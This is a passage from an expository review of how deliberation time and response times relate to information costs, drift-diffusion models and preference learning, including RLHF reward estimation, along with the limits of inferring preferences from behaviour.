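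*Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* warns that a poorly chosen model can make people seem to adjust how they decide when they are not doing so. A good fit does not show that a model is correct either. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* found that a DDM described two monkeys' choices and response times well in the moving-dots task, while *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* found monkeys' behaviour in the same task consistent with a race model.

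Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the DDM only for single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. That includes Nina's choice between two fruits but not working out a route through a building.

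## How deliberation time relates to information cost

With two options, information-cost models and the DDM can both produce the Boltzmann rule, so we can't tell from Nina's choices in one setting which is right. The two may also describe the same process, since a cost on deliberation time is also a cost on the information she gains in that time. Whether the two costs agree depends on how much she learns each second.

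### The cost of a second opinion

Suppose the fruit is equally likely to be in either kitchen. Nina asks two colleagues in turn, who answer independently and are each right 88 percent of the time. Each conversation takes a minute, so if only her time matters, the two answers cost the same. *The Cost of Information* (2018) traces this assumption, a constant marginal cost for independent experiments, to Wald's work on sequential sampling. Under mutual information, the usual cost in rational inattention, the second answer costs less. The first provides 0.33 nats, but the second adds only 0.15 on average, because Nina already has a good idea where the fruit is.

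In *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, Morris and Strack (2019) work out how this difference affects the DDM. In their model, a person watches a stream of noisy evidence about which of two states is true and stops when she likes. Each stopping rule produces a probability distribution over her final beliefs. They prove that she can produce any distribution whose average equals her prior, and that all stopping rules that produce the same distribution have the same average cost. An economist can therefore ignore the timing and treat her as choosing the whole distribution at once, at that cost.

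If every second costs the same, the price is proportional to the average increase, from her prior to her final belief, in

L(q) = q ln(q/(1 − q)) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q)

where q is the probability she gives to one of the states. The table compares this with mutual information for someone who starts at 50 percent and whose evidence has a drift of 1 towards the truth. The times are the same as those from the DDM formula with boundaries of 1, 2 and 3.

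| How sure she is when she stops | Average time needed | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 98% | 1.93 | 0.60 |
| 99.8% | 2.99 | 0.68 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |

Going from 98 to 99.8 percent certainty takes longer than reaching 88 percent, yet uses very little information. A DDM with a constant cost of time therefore does not produce the KL-based cost. Morris and Strack show that a DDM produces that cost only if the cost of a second is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the current certainty, so a second of sampling at 98 percent would cost about a thirteenth as much as one at 50 percent. They think a falling cost may suit mental processing but find it less natural when people gather information physically.

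The two costs also predict different choices when the stakes change. Suppose we set each cost so that Nina chooses to be 88 percent sure when the fruit is worth 1.

| Value of the fruit | How sure she chooses to be, KL-based cost | How sure she chooses to be, constant cost of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 98% | 94% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 97% |

With the KL-based cost, β is 2 in every row. With a constant cost of time, the β that fits her choices falls from 2 to 1.4 and then to 0.9. A learner who kept β at 2 would infer that the fruit in the last row was worth 1.8 instead of 4.

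A single stream of evidence is more restrictive when there are more than two states, and with four or more it cannot produce some distributions of final beliefs. The cost also depends on how similar the states are, which mutual information ignores. Halving the difference between two drifts quadruples the time needed to tell them apart with the same accuracy. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026) points to a further restriction, that the costs of distinguishing different pairs of states must all come from the same source of evidence.

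### Choosing what to learn

In Morris and Strack's model, a person decides only when to stop observing a fixed stream of evidence. Hébert and Woodford (2019), in *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time*, also let her choose what evidence to collect at each moment, within a limit on how much information she can process. They assume that all information has a cost and that learning nothing has none. More informative evidence must cost at least as much as less informative evidence, and choosing at random between two ways of learning must cost no more than their average cost. The cost must also vary smoothly with the evidence. This last condition rules out Morris and Strack's model, because no evidence outside the fixed stream is available there.

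The person must also do better by spreading her learning out than by doing it all at once, and each second of delay must reduce her payoff by the same amount. Her beliefs may then drift gradually, as in the DDM, or stay nearly still and occasionally jump. Hébert and Woodford prove that her choice probabilities exactly match those of a one-off rational inattention problem if her beliefs jump, or if they drift gradually and one more technical condition holds. The KL-based cost meets all the conditions, but so do many others. The result therefore shows that a process in time can produce the KL-based cost, but not that people's deliberation does.

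When the cost is KL-based, the proof also gives β a concrete meaning:

1/β = cost of a second of delay / information processed per second

Suppose Nina can process 1 nat per second and each second of deliberation lowers her utility by 0.5. Her β is then 2, and with two equally likely kitchens she is right 88 percent of the time after deliberating for a third of a second on average. If an approaching meeting doubles the loss per second, β falls to 1, and she is right 73 percent of the time after about a ninth of a second.

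Response times could show whether beliefs drift or jump, even when both produce the same choices. An experimenter could pay Nina a bonus whenever the fruit is upstairs, whichever kitchen she visits. If her beliefs drift, the bonus should change neither her choices nor her response times. If they jump and she discounts the future very slightly, the bonus can greatly change her response times but barely affect her choices.

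### When the boundary should fall

*Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) shows that when every second of deliberation has the same cost, when a person should stop deliberating depends on what she knows at the start.

Suppose Nina knows that one fruit is worth exactly 1 more to her than the other, but doesn't know which one. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, she learns only that the evidence was noisy. She is in the same position as when she began, so she should require as much evidence to choose as she did then. The best boundary is therefore constant, and her slow choices are as accurate as her fast ones.

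Now suppose that she does not know the size of the gap either. Balanced evidence after a long time suggests that the fruits are about equally good, so there is little to gain by continuing. If her prior for each value is a normal distribution with variance σ₀², the best boundary is approximately

b(t) = 1/(2c(1/σ₀² + t/α²))

where c is the cost per second and α measures the noise in the evidence about each fruit. With σ₀ and α both equal to 1 and c equal to 0.25, the boundary is 1 after one second and 0.5 after three. If the orange is in fact worth 1 more than the apple, she is right 73 percent of the time when she stops after one second and 62 percent when she stops after three.

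The approximation is best at late times. The exact boundary may rise at first before eventually approaching zero, so accuracy need not fall steadily with decision time for every pair of fruits. Averaged over many pairs, accuracy never rises with decision time if her prior is correct. Choices tend to end early when they are easy or when the evidence happens to be clear.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested this with data from 39 people choosing between snacks. They fitted a boundary of the form 1/(g + ht), which is constant when h is zero, and found that h differed significantly from zero for all but three people. This form also fitted 30 of the 39 better than an exponentially falling boundary. Comparing response times directly gave weaker support, as correct choices were significantly faster than errors for only 12 people, and significantly slower for none. People made few errors, so this comparison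 had little power. The researchers also treated each person's snack ratings as exact utilities when fitting the boundaries.

Fudenberg and colleagues report that Rahul Bhui later ran an experiment with moving dots in which the pay-off depended on how many dots moved in the chosen direction, so the true gap was known. Faster choices were again more accurate, and a falling boundary fitted better than a constant one. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that any boundary is optimal for some cost of time that varies during the decision, so a falling boundary does not prove that people are learning about the gap.

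### Imposed and chosen deliberation time

The opposite pattern appears when someone else decides how long Nina may think. Suppose the evidence has a drift of 1 and unit noise, and an experimenter interrupts her and asks which option the evidence favours. She is right 69 percent of the time after a quarter of a second, 84 percent after one second and 98 percent after four. Imposed extra time therefore acts like a larger β, but a person who chooses to think for longer may be facing a harder choice. A learner who assigns a higher β to slow decisions would often rank fast and slow decisions in the wrong order.

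*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found both patterns outside the laboratory. The same people made worse decisions when they took longer, but for a given decision time, their decisions were better when they had more time remaining.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, model imposed deadlines with a formula from the information-cost family. If p₀ is the default policy and t is the time allowed, then

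p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(u(a)/λ(t))

where λ(t), the cost of information, falls as t increases. In the earlier example, Nina prefers oranges by 1 but would take one only 20 percent of the time without thinking. As 1/λ rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 4, she takes the orange 20, 40, 65 and 93 percent of the time. An observer who saw only her hurried choices would conclude that she preferred apples.

They also derive this formula, approximately, from a process that uses the DDM. The person moves from option to option, comparing two at a time by accumulating noisy evidence, until the deadline. In this model, the DDM describes the steps that lead to the choices described by the information cost.

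### Ortega and Stocker's puzzles

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) directly tested whether more time acts like a larger β. They paid 30 people online to solve logic puzzles disguised as patterns of black and white circles. Each puzzle showed six patches, and the participant set the colours of three central circles so that every patch matched in at least one position. Only one of the eight possible answers was correct.

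Participants practised on four puzzles for 90 trials of ten seconds each. They then did 285 test trials, which lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds and included a new fifth puzzle. They could change their answer at any point, and a cue appeared one second before the end of each trial. They did not know how long a trial would last, so they could not choose a strategy to suit the time available.

For each person, Ortega and Stocker took the default from the overall frequency of each answer, then fitted a β for each duration and a set of utilities for each puzzle. The fitted β rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the duration, although nothing in the method forced it to rise. With less time, people gave familiar answers more often, especially the solution to the puzzle they had seen most. The average fitting error was 0.0347 bits, compared with 0.0498 for a Boltzmann model without a default.

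This is good evidence that imposed time raises β and that hurried people return to a default rather than choosing evenly among the options. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the model with a default, because Ortega and Stocker estimated the default from the same choices they used to measure the fit. Three durations are also too few to establish a logarithmic relationship. The experiment does not favour the information-cost family over evidence accumulation, since both predict that people do better when they have more time before an interruption.

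The fifth puzzle shows a problem for inferring goals. It was the most common puzzle with its colours reversed, but participants had not learned to solve it, and their fitted utilities for its eight answers were nearly equal. They presumably wanted to solve it as much as the other puzzles. The fitted utilities therefore reflected what participants knew as well as what they wanted, and a learner who treated them as a reward function would conclude that participants did not care about the answer.

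### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Response times are the most informative evidence because an information cost does not predict them without a further assumption. Lai and Gershman assume that people decode actions at a constant number of bits per second, so response time rises linearly with policy complexity. The rejection-sampling procedure of Ortega and colleagues also links β to effort, but a person could inspect several options in parallel, so more effort need not take more time.

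If Nina uses that procedure to inspect one fruit at a time, with a 50/50 default, a β of 2 and a target equal to the better fruit's value, she needs one reach when the fruits are equally good and about two when one is much better. The DDM predicts the opposite, and the monkeys watching moving dots did take longest when there was no common motion. This counts against rejection sampling as a literal account of timing, but not against Hébert and Woodford's model. In their model, time matches information only on average over the cases a person might face, so a near tie can still take the longest.

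Time pressure reduces accuracy in both families. In the DDM, a single change in the boundary must explain the changes in both accuracy and decision time. With a drift of 1, for example, lowering the boundary enough to reduce accuracy from 88 to 73 percent also reduces the average decision time from 0.76 to 0.23. A model with only an information cost can match the drop in accuracy but makes no prediction about decision time.

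Both families can also represent a default, with p₀ in one and the starting point in the other. If Nina's evidence starts near the apple boundary, she should reach it sooner, so her habitual choices should be faster than her unusual ones. Rejection sampling predicts no difference in speed, because the chance that a reach ends in a given fruit doesn't depend on how many reaches came before it.

Larger sets of options provide another test. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* predicts that people with shorter deadlines will use fewer distinct actions and simpler policies. A more revealing test would add an option while varying the deadline. In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' formula, a third café never changes the odds between the first two, however long Nina has to decide. In decision field theory, a third café can change those odds, and the attraction and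 compromise effects grow as she thinks longer.

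## Estimating preferences from choices and response times

People usually choose faster when their preference is stronger, so a learner can learn something about preferences from response times even without a detailed model of deliberation. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives conditions under which response times reveal which of two options a person prefers, whatever the distribution of the noise in her choices.

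### Preferences without a noise distribution

In these models, the difference in utility between two options varies from one occasion to the next, and a person chooses whichever option has the higher utility at the time. She prefers the option with the higher utility on average. A learner cannot infer the average difference from choice frequencies alone without assuming something about how the difference is distributed.

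In one example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Her attitude to risk varies, and she takes the sure payment 60 percent of the time. But the sure payment's utility never exceeds the gamble's by more than 0.83, while the gamble's sometimes exceeds the sure payment's by as much as 2.31, so the gamble's average utility is higher by about 0.05. A learner who assumes symmetric noise, as the Boltzmann rule does, wrongly infers that the sure payment has the higher average utility.

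Response times can rule out this kind of asymmetry. Suppose Nina takes 60 apples and 40 oranges over a hundred afternoons. The learner picks a cut-off time and counts how many of each fruit she chose within it. If apples are ahead at every cut-off, she prefers apples on average. In symbols, the condition is

p × F(apple, t) ≥ (1 − p) × F(orange, t) for every t

where p is the share of apples and F is the fraction of choices of that fruit that took no longer than t. The proof needs only the assumption that larger differences in utility produce faster choices. The choices made within a given time are then those where the difference exceeded a certain size. If differences above every size favour apples at least as often as oranges, so does the average. In the gamble example, the fastest choices would all be gambles, although sure payments are more common overall. The condition then gives no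 verdict, which is better than the wrong one.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from a DDM with an unbiased start always satisfy the condition for the option that the drift favours, even if the boundaries fall over time. But a habit can bias the start and make the condition misleading. Suppose Nina's drift is 0.5 towards oranges and her boundary is 1, but her evidence starts a fifth of the way from the apple boundary to the orange one. She then chooses apples 62 percent of the time, and faster than she chooses oranges, so the condition wrongly indicates that she prefers apples.

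If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that the person has never chosen between. Suppose Nina takes a mango over an apple 80 percent of the time, and over an orange two thirds of the time. For each pair, the learner divides the smaller share by the larger, which gives 25 percent for the apple and 50 percent for the orange. It then finds the time within which she made that fraction of her mango choices for that pair. If these times are 0.6 seconds for the apple and 0.9 seconds for the orange, the orange must be closer to the mango in value, so she prefers oranges to apples. Comparing average times would be unreliable, because the correct percentile depends on how often she chose the mango.

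These results are theorems, but the 2021 published version of *Time Will Tell* adds an application and reports high predictive accuracy. Its supplementary material includes John Clithero's data on the choices and response times of 31 people choosing snacks. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) extend the theory to other hidden quantities and apply it to data, including to test whether extra income adds less happiness as people get richer. *Who Likes It More?* (2025) uses response times from large representative surveys to compare how strongly different groups hold a preference.

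### How people interpret hesitation

People also infer one another's preferences from choices and response times. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences based on response times* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend who immediately chooses a film over a hike, then hesitates before choosing a film over a museum. Her choices show only that she likes films best, but her hesitation suggests that she prefers museums to hiking.

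Their model of the observer applies Bayes' rule to the DDM. The observer starts with a prior over the friend's utilities and gives more weight to those that make her choice and response time likely. As the model predicts, participants in the experiments inferred a stronger preference from a faster choice, and they used earlier choices and response times to predict a choice between two familiar options that the decision-maker had not yet compared directly. They also drew weaker conclusions when they knew the decision-maker was being careless, as they should if a careless person has a lower decision boundary.

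These experiments show how people interpret hesitation, but not whether their interpretations are correct. Gates and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cary Frydman and Ian Krajbich that offers evidence about accuracy. Players had to work out a hidden fact from a private clue and other players' public choices. When those choices were wrong, players who could see how long the others had taken were more likely to trust their own clue. The times came from real players, so hesitation did carry useful information.

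### The ratio of mean choice to mean time

If the DDM is correct, a learner can measure the strength of a preference with very little calculation. Code each choice as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. The average evidence at the moment of choice, which gave the formula for the mean decision time, is both a times the mean choice and v times the mean decision time, so

v/a = mean choice / mean decision time

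For example, with a boundary of 1 and a drift of 3, the mean choice is 0.995 and the mean decision time is 0.33, and the ratio of mean choice to mean decision time is 3.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use this identity to learn about many options at once. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that its utility is a weighted sum of them. For every pair of options the person has seen, the learner divides the sum of her choices by the sum of her decision times. It then fits the weights by ordinary linear regression, with these ratios as outcomes and the differences in features as inputs. This gives the weights divided by a, which does not affect the ranking of the options because a is the same for all of one person's choices.

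Decision times help most when preferences are strong, because the choices are then almost always the same. In an online shop, most customers decline nearly everything they see, and only the speed of each refusal shows how little they wanted the product. The table shows this for a boundary of 1, with the information in an answer defined as one divided by the variance of the resulting estimate of drift.

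| Drift | Information in a choice alone | Information in a choice and its time | Untimed choices worth one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 34 |

A learner without response times could limit its questions to nearly tied pairs. But people take longest to answer those questions, and the learner does not know in advance which pairs are nearly tied.

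Li and colleagues tested their method on the problem of finding a person's favourite option within a limited total time. They used three data sets with times recorded from people:

- 42 people chose between gambles, each offering an equal chance of two foods.
- 31 people, from Clithero's study, compared 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack, ten times each.
- 39 people chose between pairs of snacks. Fudenberg and colleagues used the same data to test for falling boundaries.

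Li and colleagues fitted a DDM to each person and used it to simulate new choices and times. They ran the learner 300 times per person on these simulated data, not on the recorded times. In all three data sets, the learner that used decision times made fewer mistakes than the one that used only choices. Because the simulated people followed the DDM exactly, this shows how much the method gains when the model is right and its parameters are realistic, but not how well it works with real response times.

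### When each pair appears only once

In RLHF, annotators often see each pair of responses only once, so there is nothing to average. The learner can instead train one model to predict the mean decision time t for any pair and another to predict the reward difference r. With a boundary of 1, the mean choice is r × t, which suggests choosing r to minimise the average of

(c − r × t)²

where c is the choice, +1 or −1. However, any error in the predicted time then passes straight into the reward. Suppose the true r is 1 and the true mean time is 0.76. If the time model is 10 percent too low, the learner estimates r as 1.11.

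Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, add a correction. The learner first makes a rough estimate r₀ of the reward difference, perhaps from choices alone. It then minimises the average of

(c − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

where T is the time the person actually took. If the time model is too low, T exceeds t on average, and the middle term removes most of the resulting error. In the example, a rough estimate of 0.9 gives a final estimate of 1.011. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in t and r₀, so it is small whenever both are small. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

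Sawarni and colleagues also prove that the variance of the estimated reward grows exponentially with the size of the reward differences when the learner uses choices alone, but only polynomially when it also uses response times. The same pattern appears in the table above, where raising the drift from 2 to 3 reduces the information in an untimed choice by a factor of about seven, but in a timed choice by less than a third. Their result applies to pairs drawn at random, so the learner does not have to control which questions people answer.

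All the response times in the experiments were simulated. The largest experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts. An existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards, and a drift-diffusion model (DDM) used them to simulate annotators' choices and response times. The corrected loss recovered the rewards more accurately than either the uncorrected loss or a fit to choices alone.

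Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid the time model altogether. Their learner chooses a function g of the two options to minimise the average of

T × g²/2 − c × g

For a given pair, the minimum is at the mean choice divided by the mean time, so the learner recovers v/a without predicting how long anyone will take. The method was tested with recorded times from people choosing between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. After training on 100 of a person's choices, the model predicted another 40 with an average error of 6 percent, which was better than a model trained on choices alone. Its estimates of how much people value future money were also higher than the choice-only model's.

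### Anonymous raters who disagree

All these methods assume that the answers come from one person, or from people with the same preferences. Preference data for language models usually pool answers from many anonymous raters who want different things. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) try to recover the average preference of such a group even if each rater answers only once.

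Suppose many raters compare two replies from a language model, each with a boundary of 1. Seventy percent mildly prefer the first reply, with a drift of +1, and the other 30 percent strongly prefer the second, with a drift of −3. The average drift is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the group prefers the second reply on average.

A learner that sees only choices concludes the opposite. The mean choice is 0.76 for the mild majority and −0.995 for the strong minority, so the overall mean is about 0.23. From this, a Bradley-Terry fit estimates a drift of +0.24. More raters would make the estimate more precise but would not move it towards −0.2. The minority's choices are already almost unanimous, so a stronger preference among them would barely change the estimate.

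Dividing the mean choice by the mean decision time gives a worse estimate, +0.37. With a boundary of 1, each group's mean choice equals its drift times its mean decision time. The pooled ratio is therefore an average of the drifts that gives more weight to slower groups, and the people who care least are the slowest.

Echenique and colleagues instead multiply each choice by a weight w that depends on how long it took, then average the results. They derive the only smooth weighting for which the average equals the drift, whatever that drift is. It follows that the average over a mixed group equals the group's average drift. The exact weight is an infinite series, but for fast answers it is very close to

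w(T) = (a²/T − 1)/a

The table gives the exact weights for a boundary of 1.

| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

Raters with a strong preference answer quickly more often, so their answers receive more weight. In the example, the average weight is 1.31 for the mild majority and 3.01 for the strong minority. The result is 0.7 × 0.76 × 1.31 − 0.3 × 0.995 × 3.01 = −0.2.

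The weights depend on the boundary, which the learner has to estimate from the fastest answers, because even a rater with a strong preference needs some time to reach the boundary. This works only if all raters have the same boundary. If their boundaries differ, the estimate approaches the lowest one in the group, and the learner gives more cautious raters too little weight. For example, an answer after 2 seconds from a rater with a boundary of 2 should have a weight of 0.5, but a learner that assumes a boundary of 1 gives it 0.004. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as raters who used the same interface.

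In simulations, the error of the choice-only fit stopped falling as the data grew, while the error of the weighted estimate kept falling. One test used recorded response times from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between money now and money later. Echenique and colleagues fitted each person's preferences separately and averaged them to get a target, then tried to recover that target from the pooled data with identities removed. The direction of the estimated preferences was off by roughly 4 degrees with response times and 6 degrees without (cosine similarities of about 0.998 and 0.994). The improvement is real but small, and the preferences had only two components, so it provides little evidence about the rewards used to train language models.

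The method also assumes that drift measures the same thing in everyone. The minority in the example might have a drift of −3 because they see the difference between the replies more clearly than the majority, not because they care three times as much. The learner would still give their wishes three times the weight.

### Comparing times only within groups

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions, using only the order of response times, and only within groups of choices that should be comparable, such as those from one annotator. Suppose an annotator makes three choices in 4, 9 and 20 seconds. The learner treats the fastest as the strongest preference and the slowest as the weakest. It then looks for rewards under which the chosen response always scores higher than the rejected one, with the largest margin in the fastest choice. An annotator who took twice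 as long over every choice would produce the same ranking. A group with only one choice has no order to learn from, so the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

With simulated response times that gave each group of answers its own speed, ResponseRank needed only 61 to 83 percent of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of it. A method that fitted the exact times and ignored the differences in speed between groups did worse than the Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't use response times.

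Recorded times were much less useful. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models. ResponseRank performed poorly with the recorded times, even though it compared each annotator's answers only with that annotator's other answers and took account of text length. It did better when it ranked comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed, scoring 3.0 percentage points higher than the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models. The ranking method can therefore work on real text when it has a good measure of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times in MultiPref were a poor measure because they included the time annotators spent rating the strength of their preference, assessing the responses on several criteria and justifying their answers.

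### Other reasons for slow answers

Reading time makes preferences look weaker. If the boundary is 1 and every answer includes half a second of reading, the ratio of mean choice to mean time falls from 3 to 1.2 for a drift of 3, and from 1 to 0.6 for a drift of 1. The stronger preference still looks stronger, but only twice as strong instead of three times. This may be why Li and colleagues lost little accuracy in finding the best option when they left non-decision time in. Estimates of how strong a preference is would lose more accuracy. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone, but not yet for one that varies unpredictably between raters. When people rate language model responses, the delay will nearly always vary this way, because responses differ in length and people read at different speeds.

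Distraction affects the estimators differently. If one answer in ten includes a ten-second interruption, the ratio for a drift of 3 falls to about 0.75. The weighted estimate falls only to 2.7, because it gives almost no weight to very slow answers. The weighted estimate is much more sensitive to very fast answers. If 3 percent of the raters in the mixed group click on the first reply after a tenth of a second without reading, the estimate moves from −0.2 to +0.08, even if the learner knows the correct boundary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attention varies among crowdworkers and propose using eye tracking to filter out unreliable times.

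Fatigue may change how much evidence a person requires. Suppose a rater with a drift (v) of 1 gets tired and lowers her boundary (a) from 1 to 0.5. A learner that uses only her choices and assumes a boundary of 1 will estimate that her preferences are half as strong as before, because it can only infer v × a from choices. A learner that uses the ratio, which measures v/a, will estimate that they are twice as strong. Multiplying the two estimates and taking the square root gives the correct drift of 1. Li and colleagues tested an estimator of this kind, but it performed less consistently than the simple ratio in their simulations, where each person's boundary was constant. Another option is to compare only answers from the same session, as ResponseRank allows.

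Few of these problems can be studied in existing data, because standard preference data sets for language models do not include response times. MultiPref is an exception, but its recorded times include more than the choice. Comparing two long replies also takes far longer than the 1 to 1.5 seconds for which Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the DDM. A fair test would need an interface that records when the annotator finishes reading and when she chooses, before asking her for anything else.

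## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

A learner can infer more from choices and response times together than from choices alone, but both are behaviour, and the learner needs a model of behaviour to interpret either. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove that even a learner that knew exactly what Nina would do in every possible situation could not work out what she wants without further assumptions.

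They describe a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. In their setting, a policy picks one action in each state, so a planner is a behaviour model without randomness. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. The learner knows π and has to find the right pair.

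### Five accounts of one policy

In an earlier example, Nina takes an apple from the front of the bowl when she is in a hurry and an orange when she has time. At least five pairs are compatible with this policy.

| Account | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | Takes the fruit she likes more if she has time, and the nearest if she is in a hurry | Orange 1, apple 0 |
| Haste, reversed | Takes the fruit she likes less if she has time, and the nearest if she is in a hurry | Orange −1, apple 0 |
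| Rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent | Follows her actual policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

All five predict every choice she will make. Mindermann and Armstrong call the last three degenerate. The indifferent planner ignores the reward function it receives, so if she is modelled this way, her behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

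A learner that acts on a guess may therefore do very badly. Suppose a colleague has to bring Nina an apple or an orange without knowing which she prefers. If he brings the apple, and it is worth −1 to her while the orange is worth 1, he falls 2 short of the best he could have done. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case shortfall to an average of 1, and no other strategy does better. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general result of this kind, that whatever the learner does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

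This is worse than the ambiguity in the scale of β, which leaves the ranking of the options intact.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

A learner can often get around results like this by preferring simple explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

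The rational account is at most slightly more complex than any other compatible pair, even though its reward function covers everything Nina does. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair reproduces her whole policy, so one short instruction turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. A few lines turn a program for the policy into a degenerate pair such as the rational account, whose reward function gives 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and whose planner takes the action with the highest reward. Suppose the shortest program for her policy is a million bits long and each conversion adds 100 bits. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100.

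Preferring the simpler account also does not distinguish a reward function from its opposite. The second account in the table differs from the first by only two minus signs, one in the reward function and one in the planner, so the two are almost equally simple.

Both results are proven for programming languages that can express the conversions briefly. Ordinary languages can, but someone could invent a language in which a single character encodes the true pair, and researchers have not agreed on what counts as a reasonable language.

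The informal step is Mindermann and Armstrong's conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. In support, they point out that a reasonable pair must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Nina's policy already includes the prices she would offer, but not those she would have offered without the bias. People disagree about such questions. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in another disagreed about which choices in the Allais paradox were rational.

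If it takes 50 yes-or-no judgements to settle these matters, a reasonable pair needs about 50 extra bits. A prior that halves the probability for every extra bit makes it about 10¹⁵ times less likely than a degenerate pair. The main conclusion would still hold if the conjecture were false, because the reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity could not single it out.

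Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Computation time does not clearly rule out the rational account. The planner would ordinarily have to run Nina's policy once for every action it considers, but an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a planner that recognises this kind of reward function and runs the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some states and rational in the others.

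### Unlimited data and computation

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines a learner with unlimited computation and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the easy version because real learners have far less data and computation, and he considers it far from solved.

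Christiano explains that if the goal is only to match an expert, a model can be judged by how accurately it predicts her. But a perfectly accurate model of Nina would copy her mistakes too, and its accuracy would not show which parts of her behaviour to discard. He therefore considers the model of mistakes the main part of the problem, and thinks writing one down may be no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

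He accepts that simple models of error have been good enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational. He doubts that such models would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

### What extra assumptions can do

Mindermann and Armstrong still see hope of solving the problem. People constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions.

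Every behaviour model makes assumptions of this kind. A Boltzmann model with a positive β excludes the anti-rational and indifferent planners. It still allows a reward for doing exactly what Nina did, so the learner must also restrict the reward function, for example by assuming that the value of a fruit does not depend on whether she is late. If the assumptions are right, even her mistakes can help the learner infer her preferences. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are worth, so the learner cannot infer their values from her move. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows about her optimism can tell which reward she values more.

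Watching Nina in several environments helps only in combination with such assumptions. Suppose someone moves the oranges to the front of the bowl, and she then takes oranges even when she is in a hurry. This suggests that she had been taking apples on busy days for some reason other than wanting them. However, the rational account in the table also predicts the new choice, because it covers every state, including the rearranged bowl.

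Even a demonstrator who makes no mistakes can remain unpredictable in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe an AI system that chooses between two treatments, aims for the highest success rate and knows exactly how well each treatment works on its current patients. The results fit two causal models of how blood pressure affects the outcome. If new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, one model predicts that the first treatment will succeed 20 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. The other model predicts 80 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second. An observer who does not know which model the system uses cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

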